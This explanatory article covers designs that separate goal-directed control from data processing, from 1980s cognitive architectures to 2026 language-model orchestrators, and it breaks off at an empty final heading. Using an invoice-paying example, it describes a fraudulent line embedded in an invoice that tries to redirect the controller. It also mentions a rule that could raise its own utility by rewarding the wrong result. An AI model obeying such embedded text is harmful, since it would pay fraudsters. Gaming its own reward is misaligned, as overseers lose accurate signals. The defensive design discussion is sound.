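# Separating goal-directed control from data processing in modular AI systems

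## What is separated, and why designers separate it

A modular AI system consists of distinct parts that pass information to one another in fixed forms. In many such systems, a controller holds the current goal and decides what happens next, while other modules process data for it, for example by extracting text from an image, finding a route on a map, or looking up an answer in a database. Psychologists and robot engineers had described designs of this kind by 1980, and developers of language-model assistants use them today. The alternative is a single learned system in which designers have not separated deciding from processing. Researchers define the separation differently and disagree about how useful it is.

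### An assistant that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an assistant that must pay the correct invoices and no others. It has three modules, which are parts that each turn a given kind of input into a given kind of output when another part calls them. The first reads an image of an invoice and returns the text. The second takes the text and returns the supplier, invoice number, line amounts, total and bank account. The third adds the line amounts and returns whether they match the total, and it contains nothing about suppliers or payments.

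The controller holds the current goal and decides which module runs, on what input, and when to stop. Suppose a controller with no preset order of steps receives an invoice with lines of 900 and 450 and a printed total of 1,350. It calls the image reader, the field extractor and the sum checker in turn. The checker returns a mismatch because the reader misread the 3 in the total as an 8, giving 1,850. The controller could now reject the invoice, ask a clerk, or run the image reader again on an enlarged picture of the total. It runs the reader again, gets 1,350, compares the bank account with the company's supplier records, and pays the invoice.

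A goal is the condition that the system works to bring about. In this example, the goal is that the company has paid every correct invoice and no incorrect one. "Find the true total" is a subgoal, which one part of the system receives because reaching it should help the whole system reach its goal. If the controller gave that subgoal to a module that chose its own steps, such as enlarging the picture, looking up the purchase order or writing to the supplier, the module would be a sub-agent.

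A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. "If the sum fails, read the image again; if it fails twice, ask a clerk" is part of the controller's policy. A programmer can write a policy by hand, or the system can learn one, usually from a reward, which is a number that rates an outcome and is used to change later behaviour. The company might score a correct payment at 1 and a wrong one at −100. The goal directs what the controller does with the current invoice, while the reward changes what it does with later ones. A controller with a hand-written policy can therefore have a goal without a reward. A single score for the whole job also doesn't show whether the reader, the extractor or the controller caused a wrong payment. Working out how much each part contributed is called the credit assignment problem.

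A module's interface is the fixed form in which it receives input and returns output. The field extractor takes text and returns five named fields, so any other extractor that does the same can replace it. A monolithic system is one learned model trained as a whole, with no designed boundary between control and processing. The company could train one on its old invoices and its clerks' decisions to take an image of an invoice and return "pay" or "do not pay". Such a model may do something like reading and adding internally, but nobody designed those operations as separate parts or can replace one on its own.

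### Three meanings of "separate"

Separation can mean that one part makes every choice about what runs next. In the invoice assistant, only the controller can call other parts, so the sum checker cannot start a payment and the extractor cannot call the image reader. An auditor who wants to know why the assistant paid an invoice has to read only one sequence of decisions.

Separation can also mean keeping the source of values apart from learned knowledge. Values here are whatever ranks outcomes as better or worse. The extractor has learned what invoices look like, while a table that the finance department edits can record the judgement that a wrong payment is a hundred times as bad as a right one is good. Retraining the extractor then does not change the table.

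Separation can also mean that data can change what the system does next only through approved channels. For example, the total on an invoice should affect whether the assistant pays, and the field for the total is an approved channel for it to do so. A fraudulent invoice may also include the line "Pre-approved: pay at once to the account below", but under this kind of separation, that line has no effect on the sequence of steps.

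A design may have one of these properties without the others. An orchestrator, a language model that controls other models and tools, makes all the choices in one place. But if it reads the full text of the invoice, the fraudulent line reaches the part of the system that chooses. Whatever ranks outcomes for the orchestrator is also stored in the same learned parameters as its knowledge of invoices. A fixed script that reads, extracts, adds, and pays if the sum agrees is nearly the reverse case. The fraudulent line cannot redirect it, since no step responds to such text, but its values are scattered through the code as thresholds that a programmer picked. A system could also have no controller and let each module start work by itself, while a separate scoring table ranks the results.

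### A supervisor that biases and does not choose

An early account of a separate supervisor came from psychology. In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) tried to explain why people can carry out practised actions with hardly any attention but have to concentrate on new or dangerous ones.

Norman and Shallice's unit of behaviour is the schema, a stored specification of a practised action such as braking or picking up a pencil. A schema is dormant until activated, and then has an activation value. Selecting a larger schema, such as "drive", activates its components, including steering, braking and overtaking. A good match between the situation and a schema's trigger conditions raises its value, while rival schemas that need the same hands or memory lower it. When the value passes a threshold, the schema takes control of action until it finishes, is blocked or is switched off.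 Norman and Shallice call this competition contention scheduling, and in their model it handles routine behaviour without supervision.

The overseer, which they call the supervisory attentional mechanism and later writers call the supervisory attentional system, acts when routine would probably fail. They name five kinds of task that need it: planning and decision-making, troubleshooting, poorly learned or novel sequences, dangerous or technically difficult actions, and actions that go against a strong habit or a temptation. Even in these tasks, competition between schemas selects the action, and the supervisor only influences the result by raising the activation of some schemas and lowering that of others. Motivation also changes activation levels, but more slowly, and biases behaviour towards the person's long-term goals. Supervision slows action and forces people to do things in sequence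 that they could otherwise do in parallel.

So the model has a separate supervisor and a separate source of long-term goals, but incoming data can override the supervisor. Norman and Shallice use this to explain everyday slips. In a data-driven error, something a person perceives activates a schema that the person did not intend. In a capture error, a more frequent habit that resembles the intended action takes over. They cite a case from the psychologist James Reason in which a man went to his garage to drive to work and found that he had put on his gardening jacket and Wellington boots. The forger hopes the line on the invoice will have roughly the same effect as the boots.

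Their neurological evidence comes from patients with frontal lobe damage, who tend to keep sorting cards by an old rule after the examiner has told them it is wrong, and who are also unusually distractible. Losing a supervisor would explain both symptoms, even though they look like opposites. One strongly activated schema would stay in control because nothing could override it, while several schemas of similar strength would keep displacing one another. The explanation fits well, but it was made after the fact, and Norman and Shallice concede that many of the attention experiments they reinterpret concerned perception and do not test their ideas directly.

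### Goals passed down a chain of command

James Albus, an engineer at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, approached the problem through his work on robots and factories. His colleagues built the first version of their Real-time Control System for a laboratory robot in the mid-1970s. *Outline for a Theory of Intelligence* (Albus, 1991) developed the design into a general account of natural and artificial intelligent systems.

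*A Reference Model Architecture for Intelligent Systems Design* (Albus, 1994) describes a hierarchy of levels that differ mainly in how far ahead they plan. In its factory example, the shop level plans days ahead, the workstation level below it plans minutes ahead, and the servo level at the bottom plans 30 milliseconds ahead and sends a command to the motors every 3 milliseconds. Each plan has about ten steps, and the level below expands the first one or two into a more detailed plan.

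Each level divides its work among four elements:

- sensory processing, which compares sensor readings with what the system predicted and so detects objects and events;
- world modelling, which keeps the best current estimate of the state of the world and predicts what an action would lead to;
- value judgment, which computes costs, risks and benefits;
- behaviour generation, which selects goals, makes plans and carries them out.

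Planning is a loop in which behaviour generation proposes a plan, the world model predicts its result, and value judgment scores the prediction. Behaviour generation then carries out the plan with the best score. Albus writes the scoring step as E = V(S), where S is a list of numbers describing the state of the world and of the system itself, V is the value function, and E is the resulting list of evaluations. In principle, an engineer could therefore replace V and keep all the machinery that estimates S. In a system that learns, V also determines what to reward and what to punish.

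Higher modules pass goals to lower ones as commands. Albus defines the goal of a task as the event or condition that successfully ends it. A command names a task and supplies the goal, the object to act on, and details such as speed. The receiving module has a library of task descriptions, which supply the procedures, tools and emergency routines, and it accepts only commands whose names match an entry. In Albus's 1991 paper, each behaviour-generating module takes commands from only one supervisor at a time, so the chain of command is always a tree, although the system may rearrange it between tasks. The ultimate goal comes from outside the system, which for a machine means from designers, programmers and operators.

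Data can still change what such a system does, through a route the designer has specified. If sensory processing cannot match an object to anything in the world model, the model may add an entry marked "unidentified". Behaviour generation may then make identifying the object a new goal, depending on its other priorities.

Earlier versions of the system also had central control without separate values. They had commands, goals and eventually a world model, but no explicit value-judgment modules. The fourth version, which Albus intended for vehicles working far from human contact, added them. For factory work, the values stayed implicit in the planning procedures or came from the human operator. Albus acknowledges that the architecture gives each problem a place and an interface but leaves many of the problems unsolved. Other designs with a central chooser were developed around the same time,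 including the cognitive architectures Soar and ACT-R, which choose each step by fixed rules.

### Control without a controller

Until about 1985, most designers of mobile robots connected three parts in sequence. The first built a model of the world from sensor data, the second used the model and a goal to make a plan, and the third executed the plan. According to *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998), planning took so long that the world could change before the plan was ready, and when one step had an unexpected result, the robot carried out the remaining steps even though they no longer suited the situation.

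Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, divided the problem differently. He objected that engineers had to build every link of such a chain before the robot could do anything, and that any later change to one link had to either preserve its interfaces or require changes to neighbouring links. In his subsumption architecture, each layer runs from sensors to motors. The lowest keeps the robot from touching things. The next makes it wander, with a new heading about every ten seconds. A third looks for open space in the distance and steers towards it. The engineer debugs one layer thoroughly, never alters it again, and adds the next on top.

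Each layer is a small network of simple machines that run continuously and send one another messages, without waiting to be called. A higher layer influences a lower one through suppression, in which its signal replaces the normal input to a lower module for a set period. The lower layer keeps running, and its behaviour takes effect again if the higher layer doesn't produce a signal in time. No part contains a goal for the whole robot. Each layer pursues its own goal, and the wiring resolves conflicts. Albus thought the first version of his own system was similar in many respects. He saw the difference as one of timing, with his system selecting behaviours beforehand, through goals in commands, and subsumption selecting them afterwards, by overriding.

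The robot spent a few hours wandering around a laboratory and a machine room. With only the lowest layer running, it stayed in an open space until something came near, and two people could herd it through doorways. With all three layers running, a faulty sonar reading sometimes gave it a destination behind a wall. It would then stop where the pull of the destination roughly balanced the push of the wall. After a few seconds, another module would detect that it was idle and start a search for somewhere else to go. To an onlooker, the robot might have seemed to give up and think again, though no part of it made such a decision. The trials were modest. Brooks notes that people and objects near the robot were deliberately kept to slow movements, and a sonar routine stood in for the unfinished vision module.

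Researchers soon disagreed about whether the approach could go much further. Kirsh (1991), in *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, granted that a startling amount of intelligent activity needs no reasoning, but argued that there is a limit to how far a creature without concepts can go. Gat considers Herbert, a robot that fetched soda cans from offices, the high point of subsumption, but says there is no record of it ever completing the whole task without a fault. Gat had built rival systems and is not neutral, but does acknowledge that Herbert's task was much harder than those systems' tasks.

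### The reasons designers give

The case for separation rests on four claims, and the early literature supports them unevenly.

One reason for the separation is software reuse. Albus reports that developers reused a great deal of software within systems and between systems for very different applications, but he gives no count and no comparison with other designs. His critics complained that the architecture forced every system into one structure, even where another would work better. He answered that a reference model describes functions and leaves engineers free to choose how to implement them. That answer is hard to reconcile with his claim about reuse, because engineers can easily reuse code only between systems that share a structure.

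Both camps claimed that their own designs made parts replaceable and denied that the other's did. Brooks complained about the chain of functional parts, while a 1991 critique by Hartley, which Gat quotes at length, found subsumption not modular enough. Hartley found that upper layers interfere with the insides of lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behaviour or to the vehicle meant redesigning the whole controller. On this evidence, replaceability depends on stable interfaces, which a central controller does not guarantee.

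Separation makes a system easier to inspect. In the invoice assistant, a clerk who sees an extracted total of 1,850 where the paper has 1,350 knows which module made the error, whereas a monolithic system returns only its verdict. Yet Brooks claimed that his design was easy to test too, because each layer was a working robot before the next was added. And although a log of calls shows what a controller did, it may not show why if the controller is a learned model.

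The reason for separation with the best historical support is that it lets people change a system's goals without rebuilding or retraining it. Two small robots of about 1990, Tooth and Rocky III, found objects and carried them back through dozens of trials without failing, but according to Gat nobody could give them a different task without rewriting the control program. At least three groups, working more or less independently, then arrived at much the same remedy, a design with fast feedback loops at the bottom, a slow planner at the top, and a sequencer between them that selects which behaviour runs and with what settings. Their convergence is some evidence for separation, but none of them compared the design with a learned system that takes instructions, and a user can now give a monolithic language model a new goal by typing one. Whether a separate controller makes such changes more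 reliably, or with fewer resources, still needs to be tested.

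## How a controller with fixed rules picks the next module

When the sum check fails in the invoice assistant, the controller has to choose between reading the image again and asking a clerk. The older designs Hearsay-II, ACT-R, Soar and LIDA make such choices with a procedure their designers fixed in advance. Each design's procedure is the same for every task, and only the information it works on varies. In all except Hearsay-II, experience also changes that information, so the same situation can later lead to a different choice.

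### Hearsay-II and the shared blackboard

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Hearsay-II in the 1970s to understand spoken sentences. A fixed sequence of steps works poorly for speech, because a clear word late in a sentence may be the best clue to a mumbled one near the start. The system's modules, called knowledge sources, each had one kind of expertise, such as which sounds make up a word or which words can follow one another. They read from and wrote to a common store, the blackboard, instead of calling one another. The blackboard held guesses about the sentence at several levels.

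*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) compares the control cycles of ten older designs with those of present-day language agents. In its account of Hearsay-II, a change to the data on the blackboard, such as a new guess about a word, makes certain modules, called knowledge sources, eligible to run. A central scheduler keeps the eligible sources on an agenda and gives control to one of them. That source adds to the partial solution, which makes other sources eligible. Fan and Lan find no general mechanism by which outcomes improve later scheduling.

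### ACT-R and competing rules

ACT-R, developed by John Anderson and Christian Lebiere, is a theory of human thinking written as a program. Its modules include vision, movement and a memory for facts. Each module communicates through a small store called a buffer. According to Laird's *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022), a buffer can hold a request to the module, the result, and a status such as "busy", "success" or "failure". Another buffer holds the current goal.

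The controller is a set of if-then rules called production rules. At each step it compares the rules' conditions with the contents of the buffers, and one matching rule fires, which can change a buffer or send a module a command. In models of human behaviour a step takes about 50 milliseconds. The invoice assistant might have the rule "if the goal is to find the true total and the sum check has failed, run the image reader on an enlarged picture". The modules work at their own pace while the controller runs, although the memory for facts handles only one request at a time. How readily this memory returns a fact depends on the fact's activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the system has used the fact.

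Often several rules match. ACT-R then relies on each rule's utility, a running estimate of how well things turn out when that rule fires. It learns the estimate from rewards:

U_new = U_old + a(R − U_old)

Here R is the reward credited to the rule, and a is a learning rate between 0 and 1 that sets how far each reward moves the rule's estimated utility. Suppose "read the image again" has a utility of 5, the reward is 10 and a is 0.2. The new utility is 5 + 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 6. A second reward of 10 would raise it to 6.8, and further rewards of 10 would move it toward 10 in smaller and smaller steps.

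ACT-R adds random noise to the utilities before it compares them, so the rule with the highest utility usually fires, but not always. The probability of choosing rule i from the matching rules is approximately

P(i) = e^(U_i/t) / Σ_j e^(U_j/t)

where the sum runs over all the matching rules and t is √2 times the noise setting s. Suppose that "ask a clerk" also matches, with a utility of 5, and that s is 0.5, which makes t about 0.71. Before the reward, both rules have a utility of 5 and each has a 50% chance. After it, the odds in favour of reading again are e^(1/0.71), or about 4.1 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The second reward would raise that to 93%. With s at 1, the first reward would bring the probability only to 67%. Noise has a use here, because a rule that never fires can never earn a better estimate.

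The update also handles credit assignment in a simple way. When a reward arrives, ACT-R updates every rule that has fired since the previous reward, and subtracts from each rule's reward the number of seconds since it fired. A reward of 12 therefore counts as 10 for a rule that fired two seconds earlier. This favours quick routes to success, but it also gives a useless rule that fires just before the reward more credit than the earlier rule that solved the problem.

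ACT-R also learns new rules by merging two that fire in sequence. If the first rule requests a fact from memory and the second uses it, the merged rule contains the fact and skips the retrieval. The merged rule starts with a low utility, which increases each time ACT-R produces the same rule again, so ACT-R chooses it over the original rules only after repetition.

### Soar and the unresolved choice

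Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began in the early 1980s, divides the work of a production rule among several rules. Some rules propose operators, others evaluate them, and others carry out the selected one. An operator may be an internal step, such as retrieving a memory, or an external one, such as moving a robot or calling other software.

*Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes the cycle in five phases. New data from perception and the memories enter working memory, which holds the current situation and goals. All matching rules that propose or evaluate operators then fire in parallel, until no more match. The evaluating rules produce preferences, such as "A is better than B", "reject C", or a number for an operator's expected reward. A fixed decision procedure uses these preferences to select one operator. The rules for that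 operator fire, and Soar then sends any resulting commands to the modules.

One of Laird's examples is an agent that hears three instructions: imagine the word "WOW", turn it upside down, and say when you last saw that person's sister. Rules use the memory for facts to interpret the first sentence, then send the word to a spatial-visual module, which rotates the image and recognises "MOM". The agent then looks up the mother's sister in the memory for facts, and its most recent meeting with her in a separate memory for past events. Each result goes into working memory, where it helps determine which module runs next.

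When the preferences do not settle what to do next, Soar registers an impasse. This can happen when no rule proposes an operator, when several operators are proposed and nothing decides between them, or when the selected operator stays selected without being completed. The last kind often means that the agent lacks the knowledge to carry out the operator, but it can also occur because an action in the outside world takes several cycles, in which case the agent normally waits.

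Suppose a Soar version of the invoice assistant proposes both rereading the image and asking a clerk, and no preference separates them. This tie is an impasse, so Soar opens a substate, an area of working memory linked to the original problem, and runs the same decision cycle there to settle the choice. Operators in the substate might search Soar's memory of past events, find that rereading corrected the last blurred scan from this supplier, and create a preference for rereading. That resolves the tie, and Soar removes the substate. In a process called chunking, Soar then traces which facts the result depended on and compiles them into a new rule, perhaps "if the sum fails and the scan is blurred, prefer rereading". The next time those facts hold, the rule fires and no impasse occurs.

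A Soar agent can use such a rule after learning it once, whereas ACT-R needs repetition. Learning a rule in one step is convenient for engineers, but it also means that one piece of bad reasoning in a substate can immediately become a habit. One-step learning is less convincing as psychology. Laird, one of Soar's creators, reports that researchers trying to model human learning closely in Soar had to change it so that agents learned a rule several times before using it.

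### LIDA and the limited workspace

Stan Franklin's LIDA draws on the psychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes share information through a common workspace. In LIDA, small processes called codelets pick out pieces of content and form coalitions around them. In an invoice assistant, one coalition might carry the mismatch in the total and another the fact that payment is due today. The workspace is limited, so the coalitions compete for space, and LIDA broadcasts the winning content to memory, action selection and learning. LIDA then acts, and the results of the broadcast affect which content enters the workspace later and which actions follow.

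In a global workspace, the competition is over information, and choosing an action is a separate step. But in Norman and Shallice's model, the action schemas themselves compete. Fan and Lan warn against treating any shared message channel as a global workspace. If a system delivers every message to every part, capacity isn't scarce, so the system doesn't need to select among them.

### Whether a module is worth running

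A controller may have several useful modules available and still do best to run none of them. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out a general test for this, the value of a computation. The controller should run a module only if the expected improvement in its final decision exceeds the cost of running it. For a module m,

value of m = E[best value after m] − best value now − cost of m

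"Best value now" is the expected value of the action the controller would take without running m. E[best value after m] is the value of the best action once the result is known, averaged over the results m might return.

In this example, a correct payment scores 1 and a wrong one scores −100, as before, and sending any invoice to a clerk scores 0. A lookup module catches every wrong invoice, but running it subtracts 0.2 from the score. For a new supplier, 2% of invoices are wrong. Paying without a check scores 0.98 − 2 = −1.02 on average, so the best action without the lookup is to send the invoice to the clerk, which scores 0. With the lookup, the assistant pays the 98% of invoices that are correct and sends the rest to the clerk, for an average score of 0.98 before the 0.2 is subtracted. The value of the lookup is 0.98 − 0 − 0.2 = 0.78, so the controller should run it.

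For a long-standing supplier, only 0.1% of invoices are wrong. Paying at once is worth 0.999 − 0.1 = 0.899, and paying after a lookup is worth 0.999 before subtracting the lookup's cost of 0.2. The value of the lookup is 0.999 − 0.899 − 0.2 = −0.1, so the controller should skip it. The lookup is equally accurate in both cases, but for this supplier it changes the decision too rarely to justify its cost, and a module whose result could never change the decision would have no value.

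The controller has to estimate these quantities before the module runs, and estimating them also takes time. A common shortcut is to consider one module at a time, but this can fail when two modules are useless separately and decisive together, as when one reads the account number and the other reads the supplier's official record of it. ACT-R avoids the calculation by using utilities that average past rewards, with a deduction for time. The average can be misleading when the present case differs from past ones in a way the rule's conditions do not capture.

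Of the current methods in Fan and Lan's review, Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration is the most similar to this kind of controller. It makes a language agent choose between answering, retrieving information, calling a tool, checking its work and stopping, based on estimated gain, cost, uncertainty and redundancy. Fan and Lan note that its measure of uncertainty is a rule of thumb that nobody has calibrated against how often the agent is wrong. This is a serious weakness, because the difference between 2% and 0.1% reversed the decision in the invoice example.

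### The dispute over purpose and reasoning

All four designs have a recognisable mechanism for choosing the next step, but it is disputed whether they also separate the system's purpose from its reasoning. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* that none of the earlier designs they examine does so fully. They propose ReSynth, a framework with three independent components: an Intellect that reasons, an Identity that supplies purpose and directs attention, and a Memory. Each works by its own internal rules, and a designer could replace the Identity without altering the other two.

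Eponon and colleagues are concerned with systematicity, which means that a system able to represent "John loves Mary" can also represent "Mary loves John". They build on the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that composing thoughts from reusable parts does not guarantee systematicity, since a programmer could let a machine write the first sentence and forbid the second. They blame current systems' failures to recombine familiar parts on the mixing of reasoning, purpose and knowledge. They say that ACT-R's goal buffer belongs to the same production system that does the reasoning, and that Soar's reasoning process itself generates the goals, through impasses. In their view, a global workspace like LIDA's provides coordination but no lasting source of direction.

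ACT-R stores the goal in its own buffer, but this does not protect the goal from the rules that use it. Laird explains that production rules can both test and modify the contents of buffers, so a rule that reasons about a total can overwrite the goal of finding it.

The criticism of Soar confuses two kinds of goal. One is the subgoal of getting past an impasse. According to the Soar manual, the architecture, rather than a task rule, opens a substate with this subgoal when its fixed decision procedure cannot choose. The other is the goal of the task itself, which can come from outside, as when someone tells the agent to imagine a word. A better objection would be that Soar gives goals no special status. Laird writes that working memory has "no predefined structure for goals", and the rules that rank operators are in the same memory as the rules that propose and carry them out.

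In both designs, only the architecture updates learned utilities, and rules cannot read or directly change them. Eponon and colleagues do not discuss this boundary, which Laird calls a "wall" between an agent's data and the numbers that describe the data. Rules in both designs can still affect utilities indirectly, because they can compute the reward from which the architecture learns them. A badly written rule could reward the wrong result and so raise its own utility.

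The case that a stricter separation would help is weaker than the criticism. Eponon and colleagues describe ReSynth as a conceptual framework and report no experiments with it. Their central proposition is that the Intellect can produce every arrangement its rules permit if its operations are closed (the output of each is always valid input for the other). This is close to true by definition. Whether the rules permit "Mary loves John" still depends on which rules the designer chose, which was Aizawa's original problem. The proposition could also hold for a system that mixed purpose and reasoning, since it does not require a separate component for purpose. Eponon and colleagues acknowledge that the need for systematicity is "an empirical bet".

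ACT-R and Soar store the goal as data that rules read, so a user can change the goal without rewriting the program. However, a new goal has an effect only if some rule responds to it.

### What has carried over into language agents

A language agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions such as searching, running code or calling other models. Fan and Lan compared the ten older designs with eight general frameworks for building such agents and 42 more specialised systems, in a collection they closed on 26 July 2026. They gave each resemblance two codes. The first records how the modern mechanism relates to the older one:

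- E1: its developers name the older design as a source;
- E2: it has a corresponding structure;
- E3: it solves the same control problem in a different way;
- E4: the organisation is similar, with no evidence that anyone borrowed it.

The second code records how much of the mechanism works. D0 is a shared idea or label, such as calling a step "reflection". D1 is an operation that the program can call, and D2 adds explicit components and stored state. At D3, a defined event automatically triggers the control action, and at D4, outcomes also change how the system controls itself later. A high D code means only that one part of the older design works to that depth, not that the whole design has been reproduced.

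| Older design | What the closest modern systems do | What Fan and Lan find missing | Codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay-II | Share messages and state, so that a change can set off later components | A scheduler that ranks contributions to a common partial solution | E4/D2 |
| ACT-R | Learn from results what to store and retrieve | One rule linking a memory's activation, the time to retrieve it and the usefulness of the action it supports | E3/D4 |
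| Soar | Diagnose errors, rewind and branch a run, and learn from failed attempts | A protected substate for each kind of impasse, whose solution becomes a rule with safe conditions | E3/D3, E2/D3 and E3/D4 |
| LIDA | Broadcast selected content from a limited workspace, or learn which agents should take part | Learning which content to admit within the same broadcast cycle | E2/D3 and E3/D4 |

Individual mechanisms have reappeared, often through independent invention, but mostly without the connections between them. For example, many frameworks can save a run and resume it later. In Soar, a particular kind of failure opens a substate, and what the agent learns there prevents the same failure next time. Saving a run does not by itself link the pause to a kind of failure or produce learning that prevents the failure from recurring.

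The codes are provisional. One person assigned them, and Fan and Lan claim no independent check of their reliability. Each D code also records the deepest example they found, not how common the mechanism is. Hearsay-II's low score deserves particular caution because none of the six groups of search terms they list mentions blackboards. They have already revised their list of gaps. They first identified six missing combinations, then found one of them in GraSP, a system that selects skills using their past success, checks each step, makes limited repairs and makes a new plan if the repairs fail.

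Fan and Lan attribute the remaining gaps partly to the way developers build agents, with memory, tools and scheduling behind separate interfaces and no part that controls them all. Writing plans and summaries in ordinary language makes the problem worse, because their meaning depends on how a later model call interprets them, whereas the architecture defines what a Soar operator or an ACT-R buffer is. Fan and Lan propose experiments to test whether restoring the old connections would improve agents, and do not claim that it would. For now, the frameworks often leave the choice of the next step to application code or another language model call.

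## How a learned controller assembles modules for a task

A general-purpose language model that directs other modules chooses the next step based on its prompt and earlier training. Developers can also train a controller specifically for this job, using examples or rewards to teach it which modules a task needs, in what order and with what instructions. Researchers did this with small neural networks in the 2010s, and since 2025 they have done it with language models that direct other, often much larger, language models.

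### Networks assembled for one question

Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues developed in the mid-2010s, answer questions about pictures. The system turns each question into a layout, a plan of which small networks, called modules, to connect and in what order. For "What colour is the dog?", one module finds the region of the picture that contains a dog, and another identifies the colour of that region. In the original design, a parser, a program that analyses grammar, produced the layout. The modules learned from questions and correct answers alone, without labels showing where objects were in the pictures.

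End-to-End Module Networks, a successor from 2017, used a neural network to write the layouts. The network learned to do this partly through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn more reward. Crawford, Rabusseau and Pineau (2018) point out in *Sequential Coordination of Deep Models for Learning Visual Arithmetic* that the layout depends only on the input, so the system cannot run one module and use its result to decide what to run next. For example, an invoice assistant built this way could not respond to a failed sum by rereading an image.

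In routing networks, also from 2017, a router picks one of several blocks (each a small network) based on the current intermediate result, applies it, and uses the output to pick the next. It stops after a fixed number of choices. An earlier design, Deep Sequential Neural Networks, made similar choices while moving through a fixed graph, so no block could run twice on the same input.

### Learning to choose while the modules learn to work

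In all these designs the controller and the modules can learn at the same time, but each depends on the other having already learned something. Suppose the invoice assistant starts with two untrained image readers, and the controller should learn to send printed invoices to one and handwritten invoices to the other. At first both readers return near-random text, so the reward gives the controller almost no information about which choice was better. Each reader improves only on the images it receives, and while the controller chooses at random, both receive the same mixture and neither specialises.

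Small chance differences can then decide the outcome. If reader A happens to get 12 images in 100 right and reader B gets 10, the controller starts sending more images to A. The extra practice might raise A to 60, at which point it makes sense to send A nearly everything, and B stays at 10. One reader ends up doing both jobs, even though each step was sensible given the state of the readers at the time. Researchers call this module collapse.

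Designers can force the controller to try all the modules or penalise uneven use, although this means sometimes calling modules that currently look worse. Designers can also train the modules separately and then freeze them. Calling a frozen module does not improve it, so modules chosen early no longer pull further ahead through extra training. The controller may still settle on one module before it has tried the others enough.

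### Pre-trained modules for visual arithmetic

Crawford and colleagues trained three perception modules, then a controller. Each picture in their main experiments is a four-cell grid containing two or three handwritten digits. In the hardest version, a letter gives the operation: A for add, M for multiply, X for the largest digit and N for the smallest.

The controller has a movable point of view and a store that holds one number. It can move its view or run one of three networks, which read a digit, read a letter, or map where the characters are. It can also add the last digit it read to the store, multiply the store by it, or keep the larger or smaller of the two. In a successful run on a picture with an A, a 7 and a 6, the controller might read the letter, then read each digit and add it to the store, which would end at 13.

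Every run lasts 30 steps. At each step before the last, the reward is 0 if the store holds the right answer and −1/30 if it does not. At the last step, a wrong answer earns −1. A run that first has 13 in the store at step 12 and keeps it there scores −11/30, or about −0.37. A run that never stores 13 scores −29/30 − 1, or about −1.97. The training method compares the reward that followed each action with a prediction of that reward, and makes the action more likely if the reward was higher. A bonus for varied choices discourages the controller from settling too early. The method needs only the reward, not a calculation of how a small change inside a module would alter the answer, so ordinary code such as a multiplication routine can serve as a module.

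For comparison, Crawford and colleagues trained LeNet, a small standard image network, to predict the answer directly from the picture. They report that the controller reached good accuracy with far fewer training pictures than LeNet, both on each operation separately and on all four combined. They show this in learning curves but do not quantify the difference.

The modular system had an advantage in this comparison because its perception modules had already learned from a large collection of handwritten characters and its arithmetic was ready-made, while LeNet had to learn both perception and arithmetic from the task's pictures. The controller also needed many thousands of practice runs on those few pictures. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a controller can learn to use working modules from few examples. It is much weaker evidence that separation itself reduces the number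 of examples needed, because Crawford and colleagues did not give a monolithic network the same prior knowledge.

### Sub-agents made to order

A language model can do many kinds of tasks when given instructions in words, so a controller no longer needs a separate module for each kind. In *AOrchestra* (Ruan, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the orchestrator creates a sub-agent for each subgoal instead of choosing from a fixed list. It specifies each sub-agent's instruction, context, tools and model.

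For the invoice with the failed sum, the instruction might be to find the true total. The context would include the extracted amounts and the mismatch, but leave out unrelated invoices. The tools could be an image enlarger and a search of purchase orders, and the model could be a cheap one that reads images. In the experiments, the sub-agent could take up to 50 steps. It returns a summary, any files it made and any errors. The orchestrator can only delegate, up to ten times, or finish with an answer, so it never works on the invoice directly.

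Ruan and colleagues tested AOrchestra on GAIA (questions that need web searches and file handling), Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) and SWE-Bench Verified (bugs in real software). With Google's Gemini-3-Flash as both orchestrator and sub-agent, it solved 80.0% of GAIA tasks, 52.9% of Terminal-Bench tasks and 82.0% of SWE-Bench tasks at the first attempt. The best results from other agent frameworks using the same model were 66.1%, 34.3% and 64.0%. Because the model was the same, its strength cannot explain the gap, but extra computation might. A GAIA task cost $0.79 on average in AOrchestra, against $0.07 for the same model in ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and acting.

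The advantage was less consistent with other sub-agents. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the sub-agent, AOrchestra solved 76% of the SWE-Bench tasks, while the simpler Mini-SWE framework solved 84% with the same model. AOrchestra scored lower even though it still used Gemini-3-Flash as the orchestrator. To save money, Ruan and colleagues used samples of 100 SWE-Bench tasks and 70 Terminal-Bench tasks.

They also tested whether choosing the context matters, using 50 GAIA questions. They report 96% accuracy when the orchestrator selected what each sub-agent saw, 86% when sub-agents saw only their instruction, and 84% when they saw everything. However, their scores for the three difficulty levels work out to 46 correct answers out of 50 with selected context and 42 with either alternative, so the advantage may be only four questions.

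None of these results involved training the orchestrator. To isolate the effect of training, Ruan and colleagues kept Gemini-3-Flash as the sub-agent and used the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B as the orchestrator. Before training, it scored 57.0% on GAIA. Training it to imitate about 2,000 runs in which Gemini-3-Flash had been the orchestrator raised the score to 68.5%. The sub-agents had not changed, so the improvement came from better control, partly because the trained model made 56% more attempts. The cost per task rose from $0.36 to $0.68.

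An orchestrator can also learn without any parameter updates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read records of earlier runs and rewrote the orchestrator's instructions over five rounds. With several models available as sub-agents, accuracy rose from 72.1% to 75.2% and the cost fell from $0.70 to $0.57. Accuracy was still higher, at 80.0%, when every sub-agent used Gemini-3-Flash, so the wider choice of models saved money but reduced accuracy.

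### Whole workflows written in advance

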